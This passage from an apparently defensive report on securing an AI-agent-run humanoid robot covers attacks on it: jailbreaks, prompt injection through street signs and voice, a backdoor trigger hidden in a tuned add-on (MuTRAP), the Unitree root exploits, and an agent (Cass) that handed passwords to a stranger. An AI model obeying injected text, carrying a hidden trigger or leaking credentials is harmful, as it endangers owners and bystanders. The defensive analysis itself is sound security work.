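RoboGuard made no difference to conceptual deception on any of the six sets, although it had cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% in its developers' own tests. Yeke and colleagues found that it sometimes drops words such as "violently" when it translates an instruction into robot commands, so it never checks the part that made the instruction dangerous. They also say that RoboGuard needs a map of the scene and a set of rules, which they supplied as best they could, so a careful installation might do better. Neither defence made the model much less useful, since it still accepted at least 90% of harmless instructions on every set.

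In these tests the model judged a still picture and no robot moved, so a model that says "okay" might still fail at the task. The figures may also make the models look safer than they are. Models that controlled real robot arms in the RoboHarm trials rarely refused, and asking a model for a verdict may produce more refusals than asking it to act.

Yeke and colleagues tested four other models, including GPT 5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only with plain harmful instructions. Those models refused 94% to 98% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER refused 88% under the same conditions but was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, so a high refusal rate for plain requests is weak evidence that a model will resist an attack.

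### Instructions in the scene

A stranger outside the pharmacy can try to jailbreak the agent without a chat account by putting text in front of the camera. Recorded Future reports that researchers used text in the physical scene to steer self-driving, drone-landing and tracking systems without breaking into their software.

The CHAI project (2025) reported attack success rates of up to 95.5% for tracking objects from the air, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for drone landing. These are the highest rates for each task, and success means something different in each, so they don't show that tracking is the least secure. Most of the tests used simulators or recorded images, though the researchers also steered a small robotic vehicle. None of the systems was a humanoid that held its owner's logins. VicOne's leaflet for the robot dog is closer to the household's situation, but it was a single demonstration.

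The robot can't ignore all writing, because its errand requires it to read the pharmacy's name, the opening hours and a notice about a wet floor. It should also follow the orders on some signs, such as "Use other door". It therefore has to treat a sign as information about the place without letting the sign change whom it is working for, which current language models do unreliably.

### The DARKNAVY demonstrations

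At GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai, the security research group DARKNAVY used voice commands to take over a Unitree humanoid robot. The attack then spread to a second robot over a short-range wireless link, and a compromised robot struck a mannequin. Recorded Future confirms the voice and wireless routes and adds that the attack could reach nearby robots that nobody was using.

Film of an event like this is good evidence that the robot moved under someone else's control but poor evidence of how, since the audience can't see what happened between the spoken words and the movement. The researchers also chose the robot, the room and the moment, and Recorded Future's account doesn't include the number of attempts, the software version or the failure rate. An owner can conclude that a voice takeover is possible on at least one Unitree set-up, and that nothing on the compromised robot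 prevented the blow. The spread to the second robot depended on the robots' radios, which the owner has to secure separately.

According to the Chaos Computer Club's *Schedule*, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao used prompt injection on the AI agent in Unitree's robots to run their own code with root access. They presented the work at the 2025 Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany. They also described flaws in the robots' Bluetooth and cloud services, and unlocked movements that Unitree's software forbids on its consumer models.

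Prompt injection normally gives an attacker only the tools that the agent already has. For it to end in root access, some program must have run the agent's output as a command with full administrative rights. This is inferred from the result, but if that is right, much of the fix is ordinary software security. The agent should run without administrative rights, and its tools should accept inputs such as a distance or a room name, never free text that another program will execute.

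Root access also lets an attacker switch off any software meant to catch further injections, which is another reason to run the agent on a separate computer.

The talk's abstract gives results without measurements. It also doesn't specify whether the injected instructions were spoken, so it can't confirm that the GEEKCon takeover worked the same way. Both claims are credible, but they don't establish how often either attack works or on which versions of the robots' software.

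### A trigger hidden by a supplier

Robot developers often use a general language model on a server and adapt it with a small add-on, a set of numbers tuned on examples of the robot's work. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in the add-on. An attacker who supplies the examples or does the tuning can plant the backdoor without touching the robot or the server. The large model is unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor.

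The researchers trained seven open models, none very large by current standards, on 5,000 examples of household tasks paired with plans. They altered some of the examples so that a trigger in the request produced a harmful plan. When a trigger was present, the models' plans contained an average of 97.3% to 100% of the intended harmful steps.

Without a trigger, the models scored at least 99.4% for keeping harmful steps out of their plans. In a household simulator, Llama 2 completed an average of 70.7% of ordinary tasks with the backdoor and 68.8% without it. A buyer who tested the robot on its usual chores would see nothing wrong. Trying random words probably wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because in versions with ten or twenty triggers, words that weren't triggers set off the attack at most 2.5% of the time.

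Al Nahian and colleagues also ran a compromised planner on a real robot, a UR5e arm on a Segway base with a camera overhead. When they asked it to serve an apple and included a trigger in the request, the robot picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand. They don't report how many trials they ran on the robot, so the success rates apply only to written plans.

The study left out tasks outside the home and proprietary models, which the researchers couldn't tune in this way. A household that uses a commercial model with no add-on isn't exposed to this attack, though it has to trust the company that trained the model.

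The supplier gains nothing until the trigger reaches the robot, which could be difficult if the robot takes typed orders only from its owner. An agent that reads email and street signs gives the supplier many more chances to deliver the trigger, although the researchers put their triggers in the request itself and didn't test whether one on a sign would work.

Some researchers suggest defences, such as hiding parts of a request to see which words change the plan, but tested none of them. The simplest precaution is to avoid tuned add-ons from unknown suppliers. Written instructions can tell a model about a particular kitchen or shop instead, and a reviewer can at least read them.

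### Recognising the speaker

Speaker authentication is meant to make the robot obey only its owner's voice. The owner records some speech, and the system turns it into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that describes the voice. The system makes another voiceprint from each new command and accepts the command if the difference between the two is below a threshold. A threshold loose enough to accept the owner during a cold may also accept a sibling.

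The robot has to check the speaker's voice for each command. If one check unlocks the robot for the next ten minutes, a visitor can give it commands as soon as the owner has finished speaking. The check also has to happen before any other software processes the words. Speaker authentication would have stopped the GEEKCon takeover only if the robot had checked the voice before the vulnerable software received the command.

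A recording or artificial copy of the owner's voice may pass a voice check. Li and colleagues treat attacks on speaker verification as a separate research subject. A home robot makes such attacks easier because its microphones pick up the owner's speech all day, and anyone who breaks into it can collect plenty to copy. A voice match is therefore a reasonable way to ignore strangers but a poor way to approve a payment or open the front door.

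It also does not protect against signs, hidden triggers or an owner who wants to jailbreak the robot. The robot cannot ignore every other voice, because the pharmacist may need to ask for the order number. The system has to accept the pharmacist's question as information without treating it as a command.

### Marking where each input came from

The runtime can label each input with its source, such as the owner's chat account, an unknown voice, text in a camera image, or an email. In the weakest version, the model receives the labels and a rule to take orders only from the owner. This may help, but it still relies on the model to follow the rule. The OpenClaw agent Cass had a warning about one named person and gave him its passwords anyway.

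A stronger version puts the decision in a program outside the model, like the rule that keeps the front door shut after the agent has read a stranger's message. This works only if the labels carry over to whatever the agent produces from the text. If the agent saves a summary of a stranger's email in its memory without the email's label, an instruction from the email can later look like the agent's own note.

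Under the cautious rule, anything the model writes gets the trust label of the least trusted thing it has read. An email agent can work under this rule by opening only a few messages in each session. The rule is much harder to apply to a robot, because almost every camera image of a street contains somebody's writing. After the robot had moved a few metres along a pavement, all of the model's output would carry the lowest label, and the program would have to block nearly everything or make exceptions that a stranger could exploit.

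Limiting what passes from the camera to the planner may protect the robot from instructions it sees. One model looks at the images and sends the planner only a fixed set of details, such as whether the shop is open, where the kerb is, and what number is on the package. The planner then never receives the text of a sign telling the robot to give its package away. A false "closed" sign could still send the robot home without the medicine, but that is a much smaller loss than giving the package away.

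Some robots have no place to make this separation because they use a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into movements. Liu and colleagues note that these models may not expose a plan or a description of the scene. Developers can label the inputs, but they may have no intermediate text to label or inspect.

### Keeping credentials away from strangers' words

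If the runtime can't reliably tell which words influenced the model, the owner can limit the credentials and data available to the session that reads them. The prescription errand splits fairly well into two sessions. One runs at home and uses the pharmacy login to confirm the order and pay. The other guides the robot through the street, where it sees signs and hears strangers, and holds only the 45-minute grant, which is useless to anyone who copies it.

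Opening a second chat with the same agent isn't enough, because the street session might still be able to open the file that contains the pharmacy login. As with a credential broker, separate user accounts are better, and separate computers are better still, because someone with root access to a computer can bypass any separation within it.

The street session also has to report to the home session, and its report can carry an injected request. If the street session can send free text, a stranger may get it to say that the pharmacist needs the owner's password. The home session should accept only a short list of messages, such as "collected", "refused" and "delayed". Anything else should go to the owner.

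This arrangement protects the credentials better than the errand, because the street session still controls the robot and, on the way home, the medicine. The arrangement also does not protect against a backdoor if both sessions use the same compromised model.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A plan checker examines the model's proposed actions and stops those that seem harmful, so it works without information about how someone misled the model. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) used a second language model as the checker. Popular Science reports that the Binghamton University team presented this work and the hidden-trigger attack at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

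PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from its description of the room. The judge then considers each action together with the actions before it. If the judge accepts the action, another language model call predicts how the room would change, and the judge uses the updated description for the next action. The judge needs this history because an otherwise harmless action, such as throwing away a box, can be harmful if the robot put someone's medicine in the box earlier.

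*PROTEA*'s test set contained 1,438 plans, according to the project page. The researchers made the harmful plans by inserting dangerous steps into ordinary household plans, sometimes with five or more harmless steps between them. They compared PROTEA with a simple check in which the judge model reads the whole plan once, and published exact figures for both methods with three of their six judge models.

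| Judge model | Harmful plans caught: simple check | PROTEA | Alarms that were correct: simple check | PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three models, PROTEA caught few, if any, more harmful plans than the simple check and raised many more false alarms. Judging one step at a time made them too quick to flag a problem. They flagged the robot for approaching a trash can and for throwing out clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. PROTEA did help the other three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, which had caught only 79%, 53% and 51% of harmful plans with the simple check. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model.

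Owners would notice the share of safe plans that the checker stops, which differs from the share of its alarms that are correct. If about half the test plans were harmful, the figures imply that PROTEA stopped 22% to 43% of the safe ones, and the simple check 3% to 10%. Harmful plans should be far rarer in a home. If one plan in a thousand were harmful, even a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms for each real one. Owners who get that many are likely to start approving everything.

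Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, called PROTEA "reasonably accurate", which seems fair for the six kinds of harm it was tested on: fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning, and the loss of important items such as keys and wallets. Lost items, the category closest to handing the owner's medicine to a stranger, were the hardest for the judges to catch. None of the six covers a payment or a door opened to the wrong person. To catch those, the judge would need information about who asked for the action and whose authority it uses, which a list of movements doesn't include.

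The judge also has to be trustworthy and have an accurate description of the room. An attacker who can alter the camera images can make a dangerous plan look safe. A judge built on the same compromised model as the planner might share its backdoor, so the two should come from different suppliers. The researchers did not report running PROTEA on plans from their own backdoored models. None of the six judges was a leading model by the time of the conference. In the researchers' demonstration, a real robot carried out a harmful plan by throwing away a medicine container. The demonstration did not measure how well the checker stops a moving robot.

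Such a checker is practical only when the robot can wait for it. In a sample of 18 plans, PROTEA took an average of 25 seconds per plan with GPT-4o-mini and more than three minutes with Grok-3-mini. The robot can wait that long before it leaves the house. If roadworks force a new route, it can stop for another check on the pavement, but not in the road.

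## Preventing takeover through the robot's radio, firmware and cloud account

Someone with root access to the computer that runs the plan checkers, source labels and voice checks can switch them off. An attacker who can't mislead the agent may therefore try to take over the robot through its Bluetooth connection, its updates or its maker's cloud service.

### What root access exposes

Root access removes the protection that normally keeps programs out of each other's files and memory. An intruder who has it can replace a plan checker with one that approves everything, edit the logs, and copy a password while a program is using it. Disk encryption may protect the files on a stolen robot that is switched off, but it doesn't help while the robot is running, because the files are already unlocked. A command gate on the same computer doesn't help either, because the intruder can send commands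 directly to the programs behind it.

The most valuable target on the Unitree G1 is the computer that researchers call the Locomotion PC. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), it controls the camera, speaker and motors, so root access to it gives control of the whole robot. An audit by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues for the security company Alias Robotics also lists two microphones, a laser scanner and a satellite positioning receiver.

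| On the robot | What an intruder can do with it |
|---|---|
| Home Wi-Fi password | Join the household's network and look for other devices |
| The robot's keys for the maker's cloud | Pose as the robot, and perhaps reach other robots |
| The agent's credentials, if the agent runs there | Act as the owner at the pharmacy, bank and mailbox |
| The 45-minute pharmacy grant | Collect the one order while in control of the robot |
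| Camera and microphones | Watch and listen to the household |
| Laser scanner and position | Map the home and learn when the robot is out |

The camera and microphones can also capture credentials that nobody gave the robot, such as a PIN typed at the front door or a one-time code read aloud. Running the agent on another computer doesn't prevent this.

### Three disclosures about the G1

Researchers have examined the G1 more closely than most humanoids. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a Bluetooth flaw that also affected Unitree's H1 humanoid and its Go2 and B2 robot dogs, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Alias Robotics released its audit the same month, and the two disclosures overlap because Makris and Finisterre contributed to both. On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, which describes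 two separate ways to get root access to the G1 EDU, the version for developers.

| | UniPwn | Alias Robotics audit | UniBLEed: local network (CVE-2026-76639) | UniBLEed: Bluetooth (CVE-2026-76640) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position needed | Bluetooth range | A G1 in the researchers' hands | A cable to the robot, or its own Wi-Fi | Bluetooth range, plus the robot's key |
| Class of flaw | One key for all robots, and set-up text that the robot ran as a command | Shared encryption keys, readable internal messages, reports to the maker without notice | Internal messages accepted without a login, and a file saved outside its proper folder | A cloud service that gave out keys without checking ownership, and a memory error |
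| Result | Root access | Partly decrypted settings, a record of data sent out, and a prepared attack | Root access | Root access |
| Maker's response | Promised updates nine days after publication | An early reply, then silence | Worked on patches and paid a bounty | The same, plus a cloud fix in July 2026 |
| Verified fix | No independent confirmation | No independent confirmation | Firmware reported, but not tested by Laflamme | Laflamme says the cloud fix stops his original method; firmware as for the local flaw |

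Unitree appears to have become easier for security researchers to work with. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* describes attempts since spring 2025 to report UniPwn through LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses. The flaws were still unpatched on 20 September. Particle News' *Researchers expose UniPwn flaws letting hackers seize Unitree robots and spread infections* says Unitree acknowledged them on 29 September and said most of the fixes were complete. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) says Alias Robotics had less success. But Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for its speed. He received $6,700 according to Modern Robotics & A.I., or $5,000 according to Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”*.

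A prompt reply doesn't tell an owner which firmware is safe to run, and Unitree has been slower to make that clear.

### Wireless set-up and unique keys

A robot has no keyboard, so during setup the owner's phone sends it the home Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. The robot should first check that the phone belongs to someone authorized to set it up, then treat whatever the phone sends as text and never run it as a command.

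UniPwn exploited failures in both steps. Every affected robot used the same Bluetooth key, and the set-up program passed the Wi-Fi details to a part of the system that could run them as commands with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, attributes the breadth of the problem to the robots' shared firmware. Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and compromise them automatically, which is plausible because the robots share a key.

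Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, found the same shared key in the Go2's phone app, which anyone can download and take apart. The app and robot also began every set-up with the same fixed message, so the robot couldn't distinguish a new request from a recording of an old one. Someone who captured the set-up traffic could decrypt the home Wi-Fi password. The study describes its ten flaws as previously undocumented, but UniPwn had already exposed the shared key and the fixed message. The Alias Robotics audit also covers the key, so a buyer who finds all three reports should count the key as one serious weakness.

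The usual remedy is to give each robot its own key, stored in a security chip, and to use a fresh random challenge for each set-up. The robot should also allow set-up only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on it. For the prescription household, the button alone isn't enough, because a stranger on the pavement could press it.

By 2026 the G1 EDU apparently had its own key for Bluetooth set-up, which would be an improvement on the design that UniPwn exploited. But the Wi-Fi set-up code still contained a memory error that could lead to root access, so the robot's safety depended heavily on keeping the key secret.

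An owner can turn Bluetooth off after set-up, if the robot allows it, and use a phone to check that the robot no longer appears in its list of nearby devices. The check is worth repeating after a restart and after each update. A buyer with more to spend can ask the maker to show, on two robots, that the key for one doesn't work on the other.

### Ownership checks in the cloud

During Laflamme's research, someone with a valid Unitree account could obtain the key to a particular G1 EDU from Unitree's cloud service. The service checked that the account was genuine but not that its holder owned the robot. According to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, a free account was enough. The service needed authorisation (checking whether a user may control a particular robot) as well as authentication (checking who the user is).

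INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the Bluetooth attack as needing no pairing or credentials. That description fits the opening message, which the robot accepted from any nearby device. The Hacker News explains that the later steps required the key, which Laflamme obtained with a Unitree account. Since Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, an attacker needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier.

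The new cloud check keeps out most strangers, but it may not keep out a previous owner, a former employee whose account is still linked to the robot, or anyone who collected keys before July. Owners should remove old accounts and, because the check doesn't invalidate old keys, ask Unitree whether it has replaced their robot's key. If a company links its whole fleet to one account, a thief who takes over that account may be able to get the key to every robot.

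Since the July fix, a compromised robot can no longer fetch its neighbour's key in the way that Laflamme's spread test required, which also limits what an owner can conclude from the test. The test, with two robots in one room, showed that such an attack could spread. It didn't measure how quickly the attack would move through a building, or whether it would work on robots with different firmware.

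Huang and colleagues report that Unitree's cloud accepted the first account to claim an unowned Go2, without requiring the robot to prove its identity with a secret of its own. Someone nearby could therefore claim a new robot before its buyer did. They also found that an attacker could remove a robot from its owner's account by replaying a release request, then claim it. Anyone buying a second-hand robot should make sure the seller has released it, then claim it at once.

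### Whether the September firmware fixes UniBLEed

Improving the cloud check does not fix the flaws in the robot's own software. According to Хакер, Laflamme reproduced them on four G1 EDU robots running firmware versions from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Nobody has confirmed whether the standard G1, a separate model, is affected.

On 28 August The Hacker News could not verify any fixed firmware version in Unitree's guidance. On 2 September Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but that it was unclear whether the public firmware included them. In December Modern Robotics & A.I., citing Laflamme, wrote that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It said the release reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked the fix himself.

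These reports don't contradict one another, since Хакер may have written its article before it learned of the release. But the only evidence for the fix is one outlet's account of a claim that the outlet's source hasn't tested. That account also refers to a single chain of flaws, so the update may close the Bluetooth route but not the local-network one.

Owners should install 1.5.5.0 or a later version anyway, because every version known to be affected is older. They should still treat the robot as exposed until Unitree's release notes name both flaws or someone outside the company repeats the tests.

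### Updates that only the maker can sign

Installing updates is safe only if the robot can distinguish real updates from fake ones. To make this possible, the maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves the company. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key. This public key can't create signatures, so someone who takes the robot apart and finds the key still can't produce an update the robot will accept.

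An attacker could recover the encryption key that protected Unitree's updates. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an unauthorised person could therefore alter an update and a robot might accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. An attacker would still need to deliver the altered file, for example by taking over the connection to the update server or persuading the owner to install it.

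The G1's configuration files had a similar weakness. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the whole fleet shared one key for the outer layer of encryption. They broke that layer completely and a second layer only in part. Despite this, they call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table also lists it as having no hardcoded secrets, which contradicts their own findings. If their view of the industry is right, a buyer shouldn't expect another brand to be safer just because it has had less bad publicity.

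Signing downloads also doesn't protect a robot that accepts new software through a cable. Huang and colleagues could copy everything stored on a Go2 through its USB connection and write altered software back without a login. To block altered software, the robot has to check the signature each time it starts, which is known as secure boot. It should also refuse old versions, because they have valid signatures but still contain their original flaws.

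A buyer can ask the maker to demonstrate both checks by trying to install an altered update on the robot and then an outdated one. The robot should reject both.

### Messages inside the robot and on its network

A robot's programs exchange messages about what the camera sees and how the legs should move. Many robots, including the G1, send these messages through a system called DDS, which ROS 2 also normally uses. DDS has optional security features that encrypt messages and require each program to identify itself. Without them, any program that can join the network may be able to read the messages or send its own.

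Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's internal messages were unencrypted. Someone on the same part of the local network could receive its sound, video and laser scans just by listening, without root access.

Accepting messages from unverified senders is more dangerous than leaking messages. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reported in February that internal messages that required no login could lead to root access on a Go2. Laflamme and another researcher then found a way to abuse the same component in a later version by altering programs stored in the phone app. *CVE-2026-76639* (INCIBE, 2026) describes a related weakness in the G1 EDU, where a bridge to the outside network passed messages into the robot without checking who sent them. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) notes that this route requires a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi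 access point.

The G1's designers seem to have assumed that anything on its internal network belonged there. That assumption is reasonable for a sealed machine with no radio, but not for the G1, which is also a Wi-Fi router.

Ghost Robotics has the same problem as Unitree. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) covers three serious flaws in a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch its cameras and steer it. Someone with a modified app could join the operator's active session without the operator noticing. An attacker on the local network could also cut off the operator and prevent them from regaining control, so a stop button in the operator's app would not help.

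Modern Robotics & A.I. quotes INCIBE as saying that "no solution has been reported at this time", but vuln.today's vulnerability page *Vision 60* lists a patch from the maker. INCIBE's advisory is the better source because INCIBE coordinated the disclosure, but an operator should ask Ghost Robotics directly. Nine months earlier, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) listed one critical flaw and two serious ones in an older version. An operator who can't get a fix should keep everyone else off the robot's Wi-Fi. This situation is common, since only about half of published robot flaws are known to have a fix.

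### What the robot sends to its maker

The Alias Robotics audit attracted attention mainly for its claim that the G1 sends data to servers in China without notifying its owner. The researchers recorded ten minutes of outgoing reports on 9 September 2025, capturing the data inside the robot just before encryption. Every five minutes, the G1 sent a report containing battery readings, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature of every joint, a list of running services, and processor and memory use.

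That is more than most owners would expect, but it doesn't include sound or pictures. The audit's summary refers to "multi-modal sensor" data, and *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer paper on the same work, says the reports included audio and visual data. The shorter paper says the team's limited inspection could not confirm such surveillance. It does establish that the robot continuously captures sound and video and has software for sending video to a cloud service.

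The paper gives the traffic to the main server as about 1.03 megabits per second, but the captured reports were only about 4.6 kilobytes each, which averages roughly 0.0001 megabits per second over five minutes. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher rate might describe only short bursts, or the connection might have carried something that the team didn't capture.

The G1's voice assistant may be more worrying for a household with an AI agent. Its connection could carry transcripts of conversations, and the robot didn't verify the server's identity. Someone who controlled the network between them could therefore pose as the server and read the transcripts, which could include a door code the owner had read out to the robot.

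An operator can measure some of what a robot sends without opening it. A router can record which servers the robot contacts and how much data it sends while it is idle, while it walks and while people talk nearby. A sharp rise during conversation would suggest that the robot is sending sound out of the house, although encryption would hide the contents. The operator can then block each connection in turn to see which functions stop working. Makers don't need a live microphone to support a warranty, though some may need joint temperatures.

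### What Alias Robotics' security agent did

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also installed an AI agent on the G1's processor and directed it at Unitree's cloud service. The agent, Cybersecurity AI, is a tool that Alias Robotics develops for finding and testing security flaws.

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The agent listed the robot's live connections and the services it could reach from inside |
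| Preparation | It prepared logins with credentials recovered from the robot, and mapped possible attacks |
| Attempted access | It tried to log in anonymously, and the server refused |
| Completed attack | None, because the researchers withheld the logins that used the robot's credentials |

The paper calls this an escalation to "active counter-operations", which goes further than the evidence. Nobody knows whether the prepared logins would have worked, or what the agent could have done afterwards. The paper's claim that the agent set off no defences is also too strong, because the server rejected the anonymous login and outsiders may not have been able to see whether Unitree's staff received an alert.

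The reconnaissance still matters because a robot has trusted connections that an outsider's computer lacks, and a program running on the robot can use them to look for weaknesses. The G1 had enough computing power to host an AI agent that does this. In the household, an intruder might use the robot to find the computer that holds the owner's credentials. Alias Robotics, which sells security for robots, concludes that robots need AI agents to defend them. A firewall between the robot and that computer would be a cheaper first step.

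### How one credential can reach a fleet

The clouds for the DJI and Shark vacuums did not tie each credential to one machine, so a credential for one vacuum could work on others. A humanoid robot can have the same kind of connection to its maker.

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. According to Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week*, Azdoufal used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated. His program catalogued 6,700 devices in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 messages, according to a summary by npomfret. DJI claimed it had already fixed the flaw that gave him this access, until Azdoufal showed that he still had live access. DJI then released patches on 8 and 10 February and paid him $30,000.

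The Shark flaw stayed open for longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, a researcher known as tokay0 says he reported it to the maker, SharkNinja, on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a penetration tester who calls the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure", the same kind of mistake that exposed the G1's keys.

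| Case | Count | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| DJI | 6,700 | Devices that Azdoufal's program catalogued in nine minutes |
| DJI | About 7,000 | The total that most commentators give, probably a later or rounded count |
| Shark | About 1.5 million | Serial numbers seen in one cloud region in 24 hours |
| Shark | 673,816 | Devices in that region whose replies suggested that they had the vulnerable command feature |
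| Shark | 1 | Other vacuums that the researcher actually controlled, which he also owned |

Headlines tend to merge these figures. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, describes Azdoufal as controlling 7,000 vacuums, but npomfret's account is mostly about reading their messages. To verify his access, Azdoufal located a journalist's vacuum from its serial number and saw its status and the home's layout. Rogerson reports that about 674,000 Shark devices responded to a probe, while CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* says the researcher monitored traffic and counted the responses he saw. Either way, the count estimates how many machines an attacker might have reached, and there is no public evidence that criminals reached any.

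Both makers could repair the flaw on their own servers. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) quotes SharkNinja as saying it had "completely addressed" the problem, and owners didn't have to install anything. Before the repair, owners could have protected themselves only by disconnecting the vacuum. Buyers therefore have reason to ask whether the credential inside a robot can send commands to any other robot, and whether an independent tester has tried.

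### The phone app that controls the robot

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to extract a secret from a robot because the maker has put it in the robot's phone app. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 507 Android apps for robots, drones and wearable devices, using software that reported 12,975 possible mistakes, such as outdated encryption, unprotected connections and secrets stored in the app.

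A manual check of 244 of these findings confirmed 197, or about 81%. The sample covered only findings related to controlling a device, so that rate may not apply to the rest. A small share of the apps accounted for a large share of the findings, so the average of 26 per app is misleading. Even a confirmed mistake in the code doesn't prove that someone could move a robot.

In the case studies, one service robot's app contained the private key meant to prove that an app was genuine, so anyone who downloaded the app could copy the key. A robot arm's app sent movement commands without encryption. Li and colleagues recovered a home Wi-Fi password from the set-up traffic of a Unitree robot dog's app, then used forged commands to move the robot. Unitree acknowledged the flaw and began working on a fix. Several of the researchers also worked on the study by Huang and colleagues, and the flaw looks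 like the same shared key again.

Huang and colleagues also found that Unitree's Go2 app passed on movement commands from any other app on the same phone, so a malicious game could have moved the robot. If the owner's phone also receives the agent's approval requests, malware on it might both command the robot and approve what it does. Using an old phone or tablet only for the robot's app would keep commands and approvals on separate devices, as long as the robot itself can't reach the old one.

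### Separating the broker, the agent and the motion computer

These flaws make it hard to guarantee that nobody will get root access to a humanoid, so designers of the rest of the system should assume that somebody might. Huang and colleagues recommend isolating the parts that control dangerous movement from the parts that deal with users, and the Alias Robotics researchers recommend keeping robots off critical networks. For a robot whose agent also holds credentials, the same reasoning supports using three separate computers.

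| Computer | What it holds | What it accepts | What it must not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | Pharmacy login, payment card, other personal credentials | Requests from the agent for a short list of uses | Any connection from the robot |
| Agent | Its own identity and its key for the model service | The owner's orders and the robot's reports | Administrator rights on the other two computers |
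| Motion computer in the robot | Its device key and the current errand's grant | A limited set of movement commands | Personal credentials |

An attacker who takes over the G1 by Bluetooth while it is walking to the pharmacy can move it, watch through its camera and use the 45-minute grant. They can't read the mailbox or the bank login, and the robot has no route to the computer that holds them. An attacker who takes over the agent can request the payments that the broker allows and send the movements that the robot accepts, but can't copy the card or install software on the robot. An attacker who takes over the broker gets the credentials, which is the worst loss for the owner's accounts, but has no direct way to move the robot.

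The agent still connects the robot to the broker, so an intruder on the robot could mislead the agent with false pictures. The broker should rely on a record from the pharmacy or the owner's approval before approving a payment, not on camera images that appear to show a pharmacist asking for one.

Separate computers can also be compromised together through less obvious things they share. If all three use the same administrator password, anyone who learns it can control them all. An attacker could also reach all three through a remote-support program installed on each, or through a router whose settings any of them can change. Three virtual machines on one computer are safer than one program, but anyone with root access to that computer can control all three.

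The agent is safer on a computer at home than on a second computer inside the robot, provided the robot connects to it over an encrypted link that carries nothing else. The Go2 can carry a second computer, linked to the rest of the robot through an internal network switch. If that network accepts messages without a login, an attacker who takes over either computer may quickly take over the other. Keeping the agent at home takes up more space, and the robot loses its instructions whenever the link fails, so it needs a safe way to stop without them.

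At home, the robot should have its own Wi-Fi network, with router rules that let it connect only to the agent and, when the owner wants an update, to the maker. These rules won't stop an attacker from getting in by Bluetooth, but they limit what the attacker can reach next. If the maker's cloud can move the robot without going through the agent, a flaw like DJI's would let an attacker bypass all three computers, so the owner should turn off remote control where the robot allows it.

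No one appears to have published a test of this whole arrangement on a humanoid, and it requires a lot of equipment for an errand like collecting a prescription. A household with a single spare computer could run the agent on it and omit the broker. The owner would then pay the pharmacy and unlock the front door from a phone, so neither the agent nor the robot would hold a credential worth stealing after the errand ended.

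## Controlling which physical actions the agent may take

Permission to use an account and permission to move the robot need separate decisions, because an agent can do harm with either one alone. A robot already in the house can let a stranger in without the door code or any other credential, since most front doors open from the inside with a handle. An agent can also pay the wrong pharmacy while the robot stands still.

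### Separate checks for authority and safety

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that an operator sends to Nurse Station 101 with medicine. On the way, its camera captures a notice saying that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The language model plans a new route to Station 103. The route involves no collision or excess speed, so a safety check would pass every step, although nobody with authority chose the new destination.

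Their design lets the robot carry out an action only if two independent checks both pass:

a ∈ Π_M(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

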